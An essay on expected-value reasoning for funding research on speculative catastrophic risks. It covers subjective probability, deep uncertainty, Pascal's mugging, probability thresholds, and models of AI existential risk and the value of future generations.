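# Expected-value decisions about risks that may never arise

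## The decision problem and its terms

Decision theory is the study of how people and institutions ought to choose when they cannot be sure what their choices will lead to. One of its harder practical problems is how to deal with dangers that may never arise. Physicists have had to consider whether a new particle collider could set off an unknown, destructive process. Astronomers ask whether a large asteroid will one day be on course for the Earth, and AI researchers ask whether future systems will escape human control. Research on such a danger costs money now and protects nobody if the danger never arises, but if it does arise, the years beforehand may have been the only time when the research could have helped. A foundation or ministry that receives a funding application has to decide whether it should pay for the work, and how much, because refusing the application is also a decision.

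### Expected value and subjective probability

The usual starting point is expected value, the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. Philosophers tend to call the value of an outcome its "utility", and the rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker who thinks rain is 60% likely must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it is worth 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected value is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. This is less than 5, so the walker should take the umbrella.

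Now suppose that the walker values the outcomes differently: 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for a soaking and 8 for a dry walk with free hands. The order from best to worst is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella at home now has an expected value of 4.4, which is higher than the 4 for taking it. So a funder has to say how much worse a catastrophe is than the other outcomes, not just that it is the worst. Counting deaths is the common way to do this. It treats the millionth death as exactly as bad as the first, which is a moral assumption, though a natural one.

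The walker's 60% could come from weather records. No such records exist for a danger that has never occurred, so its probability has to be subjective. A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how confident a person is in a claim, whether or not it is based on frequency data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* traces the idea to the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who wrote in 1847 that degree of belief is what we mean, or ought to mean, by probability. Bruno de Finetti, a twentieth-century statistician, tied it to betting. On his account, someone whose probability for a hazard is 5% would be equally willing to buy or sell, for five cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the hazard arises.

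Real bets on catastrophe are problematic because the winner may be unable to collect. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Some writers therefore consider only the price a person regards as fair for a bet, whether or not any money changes hands.

If a person's probabilities are the prices they consider fair for bets, inconsistent probabilities can lose them money. Suppose someone gives a hazard a 5% chance of arising, but gives a 6% chance to its arising and then causing a catastrophe. An opponent can sell them a six-cent ticket that pays $1 if the hazard causes a catastrophe, and buy from them a five-cent ticket that pays $1 if the hazard arises. The person loses a cent at once and can never win it back, because whenever the catastrophe ticket pays, the hazard ticket pays too. Philosophers call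 a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book, and they use it to argue that a rational person's probabilities must obey the rules of probability. But on the most permissive version of the subjective view, a person may hold almost any probabilities that are consistent and change in the prescribed way when new evidence comes in, so two researchers can put the same hazard at 5% and at 0.005% without either making a mistake in the arithmetic.

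### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight drew an older contrast in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He reserved the word "risk" for measurable uncertainty and "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. With a risk, one knows how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with house fires. With an uncertainty, the situation is too nearly unique for anyone to assemble such a group.

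Knight thought that people calculate with unmeasurable uncertainties all the time. They express an opinion as a number of successes in a number of trials, then feel toward it as they would toward any other probability. Knight wrote that in a single isolated case, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference to conduct. He added that an intelligent person hardly ever considers a case in complete isolation, and that how often decisions of similar importance recur in a lifetime ought to affect one's attitude to each. He made an exception for a decision that puts one's whole fortune or life at stake. A decision about a catastrophe that could end a civilisation seems to be the same kind of exception on the largest scale.

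Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the problem or the probabilities to put into it. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the policy research institute RAND, also include ignorance or disagreement about how to value the outcomes. Knight was concerned with whether a case belongs to a group that someone could count, whereas deep uncertainty extends to the model itself and to disputes between people. Every member of a panel may have a definite subjective probability, and the panel may still face deep uncertainty because its members cannot agree on how the danger would come about.

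### Three quantities and a formula

Someone who calls a speculative danger "one per cent likely" may have any of several things in mind. One is the probability that the risk arises, meaning the chance that the conditions for the feared outcome ever come about: somebody builds the machine, say, or a large asteroid turns out to be on course for the Earth. Another is the probability of catastrophe if the risk does arise, since people may still deflect the asteroid. A funder also needs the marginal effect of the grant, which is the change in the probability of catastrophe that this one grant brings about. For a grant that makes a hazard less deadly once it exists, the three fit together like this:

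Expected benefit = P(risk arises) × reduction in P(catastrophe, given that it arises) × magnitude

Suppose a hazard has a 5% chance of ever arising and, if it arises, a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills one million people. A $50 million research programme would lower that 20% to 19%. The programme would save 0.05 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 500 lives in expectation, at $100,000 each. If the hazard had only a 0.5% chance of arising, the programme would save 50 lives in expectation, at $1 million each.

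| | Hazard 5% likely to arise | Hazard 0.5% likely to arise |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths without the programme | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected deaths with the programme | 9,500 | 950 |
| Expected lives saved | 500 | 50 |
| Cost per expected life saved | $100,000 | $1 million |

An "expected life" is an average over possible futures, and there is no possible future in which the grant saves 500 people. At the 5% figure, the programme lowers the probability of catastrophe, as estimated today, from 1% to 0.95%, a change of one in 2,000. In the other 1,999 cases, the $50 million makes no difference to whether a catastrophe happens, usually because the hazard never arises.

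Confusing these quantities can make the programme look twenty times better than it is. One mistake is to multiply 5% by 20% by a million, which gives 10,000 expected deaths, and then credit the programme with preventing all of them, at $5,000 each. Another is to forget that the hazard may never arise and multiply one percentage point by a million, which also gives 10,000 lives at $5,000 each. The two results match only because of the figures used here.

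The formula treats the chance that the hazard arises as fixed, so it would need another term to cover a grant meant to stop anyone from building the dangerous machine. The reduction can also be negative, because research on a danger can bring that danger closer.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, separated two of the quantities in its 2023 essay contest on AI (Schukraft and Favaloro 2023). Entrants could write on the probability that somebody develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, by 1 January 2043. Or they could write on the probability that, if AGI exists by 2070, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe, one that destroys it or its future prospects, through loss of control over an AGI system. Because the two dates differ, multiplying the two answers does not give the probability of any particular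 event. Neither question covered what a grant would change.

Definitions can create a similar gap. In one entry, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) put the probability of what they called transformative AGI below 1%. They deliberately defined the term strictly, excluding a superhuman AGI that was expensive to run and a cheap one with uneven abilities. An AGI that is expensive to run could still be dangerous, so a reader who accepted their figure in full would still lack an estimate of the probability that the risk arises.

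In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones multiplies the effectiveness of spending by the size of the risk and the value of a life. He assumes that a 1% increase in spending would cut the risk of extinction by at least 0.01% of its size, which gives an effectiveness of 0.01. He takes the risk to be 1%. US agencies commonly value a life at about $10 million, or about 180 times average annual consumption. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, and Jones concludes that it could be optimal to spend at least 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk.

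Jones, though, asks how much to spend assuming that AI will be developed, so the probability that the risk arises is in effect 1. Someone who gave the dangerous kind of AI an even chance of appearing would halve both the 1% and the 1.8%. In Jones's fuller model, a risk of 0.5% instead of 1% lowers the best level of spending from 15.8% of GDP to 8.3%, and the best level can be zero where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. The effect of spending is his least certain input. In his simulations, he varies the share of the reducible risk that spending a whole year's GDP would remove from 0 to 0.99, and so comes close to conceding that nobody knows the value.

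US agencies value a life saved at $10 million. By that standard, the programme in the example is well worth funding at $100,000 per life and still worth funding at $1 million. Its break-even probability is the lowest probability of the risk arising at which the programme is still worth its cost. A charity that could save lives elsewhere for less than $100,000 each would reject the programme at either figure.

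### What makes the case hard

The example simply assumes the 5%. A real funder has to estimate it, and for a hazard that has never arisen there are no frequency data, so the estimate rests on somebody's judgement. The formula multiplies its terms, so a tenfold disagreement over the 5% changes the cost of saving a life tenfold. The same problem applies to the one percentage point by which the programme is supposed to help, because nobody can test the programme against a hundred catastrophes and count the results.

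The decision also comes only once. Part of the traditional argument for maximising expected value is that the policy gives the best results over many decisions, which doesn't help a funder who faces one enormous hazard. Spreading the money over many hazards helps only a little. If a funder spent $50 million on each of fifty unrelated hazards like the one in the example, the chance that at least one hazard arises would be about 92%, but the chance that any of the programmes averts a catastrophe would be only about 2.5%, for a total outlay of $2.5 billion. Defenders of expected value have another argument that does not depend on repetition. It rests on representation theorems, which are proofs that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions will choose as if to maximise expected utility. Whether a funder in a case like this must meet those conditions is disputed.

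Quantitative analysis seldom reaches more than a few decades ahead. Lempert and colleagues attribute this partly to well-known failures, including the Club of Rome's "Limits to Growth" study and the failure to foresee the sudden, peaceful end of the Cold War. They also note that the future will be shaped by the decisions of people living then, a difficulty that better forecasting would not remove. In the example, this shrinks the programme's one-point reduction, because the hazard may turn up in a form that today's research does not fit, or a richer generation may deal with it at a fraction of the price.

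If the funder could hold the money until the hazard had arisen, and then run the same programme to the same effect, waiting would be better. The $50 million, if spent, would save an expected 10,000 lives at $5,000 each, and there is a 95% chance that the funder would never have to spend it. The case for paying early therefore depends on a late programme achieving less. Research takes years, and some hazards may give no clear sign until the harm is under way, so the evidence that would justify the grant may come too late for the grant to help. The loss of effect from a delay is another quantity that nobody has measured.

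### Four positions

Expected utility theory is the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), although unbounded values and imprecise probabilities are among the main challenges to it. Its supporters hold that a funder should multiply the best available probability, however small or subjective, by the stakes, and pay if the result beats the other uses of the money. Others would discount very small probabilities and speculative estimates, since otherwise anyone could extract money by naming a large enough payoff, a case philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Many who study deep uncertainty would not rely on a single probability. They would either use a range of probabilities (an imprecise probability) or look for policies that do reasonably well across many plausible futures. Sceptics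 about the estimates hold that experts cannot reliably produce such numbers, and that governments should not base policy on them.

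## The case for multiplying probability by stakes

Supporters of expected value accept that most spending on speculative dangers will turn out to have achieved nothing. They would still fund the $50 million programme in the example, which has a 1 in 2,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, if no other use of the money was expected to do more good. They argue that a funder who ignores chances this small undermines its own goals, and that people already act on much smaller chances without finding it odd. They also cite the size of the stakes, although this is as hard to estimate as the probability.

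### What goes wrong for an agent who does otherwise

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known representation theorem for expected utility. The most relevant of its consistency conditions here is independence. If a funder prefers A to B, it should also prefer a 5% chance of A to a 5% chance of B, as long as the other 95% is the same in both cases. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, an introduction to the theorem, mentions the well-known argument that violating such a condition can turn a person into a money pump, someone who accepts a series of trades that each seem attractive when offered but ends up poorer with nothing in return.

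A funder that treats every probability below 1 in 1,000 as zero can make trades that leave it worse off whether or not the hazard arises. Suppose it holds a contract under which a laboratory will run the $50 million programme, at the funder's expense, if and only if the hazard arises, and that the late start does no harm. Today the funder counts the 5% chance of having to pay but ignores the 1 in 2,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. The contract therefore looks like a pure cost, and the funder pays the laboratory $100,000 to cancel it. If the hazard then arises, the programme has a 1 in 100 chance of averting a million deaths. The funder does count a chance of that size, so it pays an extra $100,000 to get the contract back. It is now $200,000 worse off than if it had done nothing. If the hazard never arises, it is $100,000 worse off.

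A funder that foresaw the second trade could keep the contract, but it would then be acting as though the 1 in 2,000 chance mattered. It could instead resolve never to buy the contract back, but if the hazard arose, sticking to that would mean turning down a programme it considered well worth the money.

The theorem does not specify the utility function, however. A funder for whom the millionth life saved adds almost nothing could satisfy every condition and still refuse the grant. Multiplying probability by the number of lives therefore needs further justification, and Carlsmith and Balasubramanian offer several arguments for it in *Expected Utility Maximization*. They aim to show that it can be right to "predictably lose", for example by choosing a 1% chance of saving a thousand lives over saving one for certain. One of their arguments is that there is nothing special about being saved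 when a coin lands heads rather than tails.

Suppose a thousand people hold lottery tickets numbered from 1 to 100, with ten people to each number. Under one scheme, a number is drawn and the ten people holding it are saved. Under the other, all thousand are saved if the number drawn is 1, and otherwise nobody is. Each person has a 1% chance of being saved either way. If it makes no difference to anyone which number saves them, the schemes are equally good, so a 1% chance of saving a thousand is as good as saving ten for certain, and better than saving one. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian also ask what everyone would prefer. If one person chosen at random were saved for certain, each of the thousand would have a 0.1% chance of living. Gambling on saving everyone would give each of them a 1% chance, so they would all vote for the gamble.

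Someone who thinks it matters in itself whether people live or die together can reject the lottery argument. But this objection gives a funder little reason to ignore extinction, because most people who hold this view think everyone dying at once is worse than the same number of separate deaths.

The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects the conclusion that only expected-utility maximisers are rational. Her *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* defends "risk-weighted" agents, who may give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble, against two critics, Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs. The theory's effect on catastrophe prevention depends on whether the agent evaluates the state of the world or the difference its own money makes. One simple risk-averse rule squares the probability of the better outcome. In the example, the programme raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 99% to 99.05%.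 Squaring both figures almost doubles the weight of that improvement, which strengthens the case for the grant if the funder cares about the state of the world. A funder who cares about not having wasted the money would apply the rule to the difference the money makes, square 1 in 2,000 to get 1 in 4 million, and probably refuse.

The alternatives to expected value also have problems. *Puzzles for some* discusses an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas that any theory of uncertain prospects must be timid, reckless or intransitive. A timid theory sometimes rules out accepting a slightly lower probability for any gain, however large. A reckless theory favors ever larger payoffs at ever smaller probabilities, and an intransitive one allows circular preferences. Expected value with unlimited stakes is reckless in this sense, and its critics call the result fanaticism.

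### Small risks in ordinary life

In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Gregory Lewis accepts that expected-value reasoning may fail at probabilities such as 10⁻²⁰. But he argues that the worry about Pascal's mugging is out of place at one in a million or above, because people routinely act on risks of that size and consider it prudent.

Lewis's main example is aviation. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and he puts the chance of a failure on a typical flight at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Very few failures lead to a fatal crash. The latest such crashes he could find happened in the 1990s, and he takes one per million flights as a comfortable upper bound on their rate. Airlines nevertheless use aircraft that can land on the remaining engine, and pilots practise engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off. A pilot who skipped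 a briefing would almost certainly land safely, so a single briefing must reduce the chance of a crash by much less than one in a million. Few people would call these precautions a case of Pascal's mugging.

Civil engineering is similar. Lewis thinks structures plausibly collapse at a rate of about one per million structure-years or lower, and each inspection contributes only a small part of that safety. He also mentions planetary defence, the work of finding and deflecting asteroids. He puts the rate of "planet killer" collisions between one in a million and one in ten million per century, and thinks most people are glad that somebody is working on the problem.

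Airlines make millions of flights, so a precaution that prevents one crash in a million flights will prevent actual crashes, and the statistics will show it. A funder of speculative research lacks that advantage. Asteroid defence is closer to the funder's case, since there is only one Earth to protect, but the record of past impacts still gives an idea of the rate. Lewis's examples make it hard to dismiss a probability just because it is small, but they are less help in deciding whether a guessed one-in-a-million figure deserves the same treatment as a measured one.

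Lewis admits that people may be over-insured, and that slightly laxer airline safety might be worth an extra disaster or two a year. But he says this would be a mistake in the calculations and wouldn't show that the precautions were wrong in principle.

Lewis also points out that the size of a risk depends on how one divides it up. By his rough estimate, crossing a road in Britain without looking both ways carries about an 8 in a million chance of injury. At one crossing a day for eighty years, that comes to about one chance in five. People who ignored risks below 1 in 100,000 would never look before crossing, and would end up with a lifetime risk that nobody would accept. Lewis therefore loosens his own threshold, so that a risk counts if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it up.

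A post on the blog Overcoming Bias, *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, applies the same objection to decisions by groups. Under a fixed cut-off, the right advice might be for one person to stay away from a project but for a hundred people to take on the same project together, because they would have about a hundred times the chance of success.

The post's main comparison is with political campaigning. It puts the chance that one volunteer swings a US presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. People argue that the candidates are too alike for this to matter, or that the chance is smaller than the volunteers think. But according to the post, nobody dismisses campaigning just because it combines a low probability with a high payoff.

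Voting can likewise be worthwhile even when one vote is very unlikely to decide the election. On one early estimate that Lewis cites, the probability of casting the decisive vote is k/n, where n is the number of voters and k is between 1 and 10, depending on how close the election is. If ten million people all vote, and the better government would be worth $1,000 to each of them, the chance of being decisive is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million, and the stakes are $10 billion. The vote therefore has an expected value to the population of between $1,000 and $10,000. In a country ten times the size, the chance would be ten times smaller and the stakes ten times larger, so the expected value would be the same.

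People also vote for other reasons, such as keeping up the habit on which democracy depends, so the fact that they vote does not prove that they accept this calculation. Election forecasters can also estimate the odds from past results. Still, anyone who thinks a one-in-a-million chance is never worth acting on has to say that a vote's expected effect on the result is no reason to cast it.

### Ten per cent, and the chance of making a difference

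When critics compare work on AI safety to Pascal's mugging, its defenders often reply that the risk is far from tiny. Some people in the field put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% or more. A patient offered an operation with a 10% death rate would not call the danger negligible, and even a 1% risk is enormous by the standards of aviation.

In 2026, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that this reply relies on the wrong probability. He says a case is a Pascal's mugging when one's own action has only a tiny chance of making the difference, even if the harm itself is likely. In his example, God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for a passer-by's wallet. The passer-by thinks the stranger is absurdly unlikely to be able to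 do this, but the coin decides the fate of so many people that the expected value still favours paying. The stranger says this can't be a Pascal's mugging because the chance of hell is 50%, but on Thornley's account it is one, because paying is so unlikely to change the outcome.

The stranger is right about the 50%, but that is no reason to hand over the wallet. The passer-by needs to know the marginal effect, which is how much handing it over would change the probability of catastrophe, and the stranger has given only the probability itself. A grant application that states only that "experts put this risk at 10%" likewise omits how much the grant would change the risk.

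Thornley, however, does not think that working on AI safety is a Pascal's mugging. In his view, the outcome is still far from settled, and most of his readers are at most about four steps of acquaintance away from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so they can influence decisions indirectly. He concludes that the chance of averting catastrophe is high, or at least high enough, and far above the stranger's odds. Exceeding those odds is an easy standard to meet, and he gives no figure. The Overcoming Bias post offers a guess that a talented person who devotes a career to averting a major global catastrophe has a chance of success one or two orders of magnitude below a campaigner's chance of swinging an election. That works out at between one in a million and one in a billion, which is mostly below the range that Lewis was prepared to defend.

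A government can often assume that it could substantially reduce a high risk if it tried, so the short reply about 10% may be good enough for national policy. An individual can't assume this, but individual contributions add up. If 10,000 people together lowered the risk by one percentage point, the average contribution would be one in a million. If they all followed a rule of ignoring chances that small, none of that reduction would happen.

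The calculation also has to include the chance of doing harm. In Thornley's story, the stranger either fixes the coin or does nothing, whereas a research project on AI could speed up the technology it was meant to make safe. Some people in the field believe that respected projects are raising the risk, though they disagree about which ones. If a project has 3 chances in a million of averting a catastrophe and 2 in a million of causing one, it lowers the net risk by only 1 in a million, and a small error in either figure could mean that it raises the risk instead.

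### Future generations

Slightly reducing the probability of a disaster may still be worthwhile if the stakes are large, and some philosophers think the stakes of human extinction are larger than those of any other problem people could spend money on. The argument goes back to Derek Parfit, who in 1984 compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. He argued that the second would be many times worse because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord developed the idea into a case for giving existential risks priority over problems such as poverty and global health.

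If, for illustration, humanity would otherwise last another million years, with ten billion people born each century, extinction now would prevent 100 trillion lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth 100 million lives in expectation. With stakes that large, a funder would hardly need to know whether the probability was 10% or 0.1%.

Several people who find this convincing also believe that the risk is high. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that on most assumptions a higher risk weakens the case for reducing it, although the opposite seems natural. He does not question expected value or the importance of future people.

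His starting point is a simple model which, as Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, acknowledges, comes from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Each century also carries the same risk of extinction, r. Let W be the value of the whole future, seen from the start of a century. Humanity survives the century with probability 1 − r, gains v, and then faces the same prospect again:

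W = (1 − r)(v + W), which gives W = v(1 − r)/r

Surviving this century is therefore worth v + W = v/r. Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of survival goes up by f × r, so the gain is:

f × r × v/r = f × v

The model assumes the same extinction risk in every century, so the gain from halving this century's risk does not depend on how high the risk is. At 20% per century, surviving this century is worth five centuries of human life, and halving the risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, for a gain of half a century. At 2%, survival is worth fifty centuries, but halving the risk adds only one percentage point, and the gain is again half a century. When the risk is higher, the programme removes more of it, but humanity can also expect a shorter future if it survives this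 century.

The gain can never exceed v, the value of one century. Thorstad notes that removing a trillionth of this century's risk would be worth a trillionth of a century of human life, and that lifting several people out of poverty might be worth more. But a century in the lives of several billion people is still worth a great deal, so a programme that removed a thousandth of the risk could be an excellent use of money. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may be valuable, but disputes that its value is astronomical.

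He then relaxes the assumptions. If people compare equal absolute reductions, such as one percentage point off 20% and one percentage point off 2%, the reduction is worth a tenth as much at the higher risk. A 10% cut in the risk of every future century would be worth five-ninths of a century if the risk is 20%. If each century is better than the last, with the second worth 2v, the third 3v and so on, then cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v/r. That can exceed the value of one century, but a 10% cut is worth only half a century at a risk of 20%, compared with fifty centuries at 0.2%.

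### High risk now, low risk later

Defenders of the argument from future generations can reply that the risk will change over time. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation becomes able to destroy itself before it learns to control its own technology, and that one that survives this "time of perils" may be safe for a very long time. If he is right, surviving this century could lead to a long future, so a high risk now would be a reason to act.

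Thorstad accepts that this can rescue the argument, but only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. His figures, in centuries of human life, show how much the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk depends on both conditions. They assume that the risk is 20% throughout the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
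|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3 | 0.1 |

He illustrates the effect of duration with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, the person should do a great deal to survive it, because a long life may follow. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever precautions they take on the first day, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

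The risk might fall so far and so soon because humanity will grow wiser, as Sagan and Ord hope. Thorstad finds this too vague, and tests it on unity, one of the virtues Ord lists. Two countries each already contain over 15% of the world's people. If every country now protects only its own people, merging them all would multiply the number of people whose safety those two governments consider by less than seven, and Thorstad thinks the argument needs an effect orders of magnitude larger. Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety and eventually drive the risk toward zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments available, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas people who think the risk is high mostly blame new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety,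 which the same people dispute.

Others expect settlements on other planets to protect humanity. That would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks over the next century at 1 in 10,000, a tiny part of his one-in-six total. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. Many of his opponents care most about this possibility, so his case against a time of perils is incomplete.

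Thorstad's opponents also don't need to be sure that the risk will fall. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humanity's surviving a full billion years. A constant risk of 20% per century implies great confidence that humanity won't last, since it leaves about 1 chance in 70,000 of surviving even 5,000 years. Suppose someone gives this bleak picture a 90% probability and a two-century time of perils, followed by a risk of 0.01% per century, the other 10%. On Thorstad's own figures, a 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the bleak picture were certain. Nearly all of that value comes from the hypothesis this person thinks is probably false. Supporters of expected value will accept this, but a funder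 who already distrusts small chances of large payoffs will have the same worry about the magnitude as about the probability.

### What a planner would pay

People can argue for spending on extinction risks without relying on the distant future. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for the economic growth AI might bring. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable job better than people and takes over the main decisions. If its goals match human interests, the economy grows at perhaps 30% a year, compared with 1.75% without it. If they don't, people may die out. In the baseline, the planner discounts future welfare at 3% a year, so welfare a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as welfare today.

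The result depends mainly on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. With a coefficient of 1.5, which the paper treats as realistic, the planner would develop the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28%. That threshold rises to about 45% with a coefficient of 1, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare.

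The gap is large because, at 1.5, welfare has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed. The model sets welfare at zero, the same as being dead, when consumption falls to a subsistence level, and the published results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times that level. People today would then already have more than 99% of the highest welfare that consumption could give them, so growth could add almost nothing and there is no reason to gamble for it. If present consumption were only 100 times the subsistence level, the same formula would allow a risk of about 6%. The 0.28% therefore depends on the consumption level at which the model assumes life stops being worth living, as well as on how people feel about risk.

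Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the risk if nobody could stop the AI. They use the coefficient of 1, which they regard as conservative, because above 1 the planner would give up almost all consumption. To remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. To remove a 1% chance of extinction immediately and another 1% chance fifty years later, the planner would give up about 25% in the baseline case and at least 10% for every combination of growth and discount rates they try.

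These shares are so large partly because the planner is paying out of an economy that grows at 30% a year. Someone reduced to an eighth of today's consumption would be back at today's level within eight years. At lower growth rates, the planner would pay less. The paper notes other limits, including that the model uses a single number for both aversion to risk and willingness to shift consumption over time, and that nobody knows whether attitudes estimated from individual choices apply to the survival of humanity.

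Growiec and Prettner compare these figures with actual spending, which one estimate put at around $50 million in 2020 for catastrophic risks from AI, and conclude that underinvestment is colossal. But the figures are what their planner would pay to remove the risk completely, which no research programme offers. Their formula also gives the value of a smaller reduction. Lowering the chance of immediate extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point would be worth about 0.2% of consumption a year, or roughly $39 billion a year for the United States alone at its 2023 level of consumption. The model does not include how much risk a given amount of research removes, so it cannot show whether spending even $39 billion a year would achieve that reduction.

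## The case for discounting very small probabilities and speculative estimates

The arguments for paying all depend on multiplying a probability by the stakes and accepting the result without adjustment. People refuse to do this for two reasons. Some think a probability can be so small that a sensible person should give it little or no weight, even when the figure is correct. Others would act on a small probability they trusted, but think an enormous expected benefit calculated from very little evidence is probably wrong. The two views are easy to confuse because people who hold either one would turn away a stranger who promised astronomical rewards, but the views can lead to different decisions about an ordinary speculative grant.

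### Pascal's mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of eternal life justifies living as a believer, because the reward is infinite. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, asked whether a finite payoff could have the same effect. He imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3^^^^3 people if refused. That number is far larger than 3^^^3, which is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high.

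Yudkowsky's worry came from Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor that gives a hypothesis a lower probability the longer the computer program needed to specify it. Each extra binary digit halves the probability. But a very short program can specify 3^^^^3, so the number of victims can grow far faster than the probability shrinks. An AI that reasoned this way might let the stranger's threat outweigh everything else on Earth. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars, but that he had no satisfactory solution.

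*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the problem into a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magic powers, and Pascal assigns a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion that he has them and will keep any promise he makes. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, and Pascal would lose only one by accepting. He counts every happy day equally and has no aversion to risk, so he hands over the wallet.

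Baumann (2009) pointed out that the mugger names the reward only after Pascal has fixed the probability. Pascal could have insisted on hearing the promise first and lowered his probability as the promise grew. He had already done this when he judged the mugger much less likely to repay 20,000 livres than 100. If the probability falls at least as fast as the reward rises, a bigger promise never makes a better offer. Yudkowsky's readers considered a similar idea. The archived encyclopedia entry *Pascal's mugging* quotes a comment by the economist Robin Hanson that mentions giving a low prior probability to states of the world in which many people get hurt. But there must be some reason for the probability to fall so fast, and Occam's razor alone does not provide one.

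The problem can also arise without magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a later dialogue, the mugger asks for a pint in a pub. His argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and on the tiny chance that an everyday action will change it.

### Treating small probabilities as zero

The oldest proposal is to ignore very small probabilities. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) traces it to a letter the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714. The naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon later set the threshold at 1 in 10,000. This was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next day, which Buffon thought such a man ignores. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who defended the proposal in 2019, prefers a threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion. A grant with a one-in-a-million chance of averting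 a catastrophe would be worthless under Buffon's threshold but count in full under Monton's.

Nicholas Smith, another recent supporter, argues that a usable rule must allow a margin of error, because nobody can calculate probabilities with unlimited precision. Everyone agrees that a person may ignore an outcome with a probability of exactly zero, so Smith concludes that people may also ignore outcomes whose probability is within that margin of zero. Wilkinson (*In defence of fanaticism*, 2022) objects that this new rule would need a margin of error too. If people may ignore anything below one in a million, they may also ignore anything below two in a million, then three in a million, and eventually everything. Smith seems to prefer a margin that varies from one decision to another, which avoids this result but would not always justify refusing Pascal's mugger.

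Monton argues against taking long shots on the grounds that people live only once. Long shots do well as a policy if repeated often enough, but nobody lives long enough to repeat a one-in-a-quadrillion gamble until it succeeds. Wilkinson accepts that this argument has some force when people are planning their own lives. But he replies that in moral decisions, how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and if they all maximise expected value, some of their long shots will succeed. This reply works for independent gambles but is weaker for a single shared hazard. Ten thousand donors to asteroid defence are all betting on the same asteroids, and if none is heading for the Earth, none of their donations will have achieved anything.

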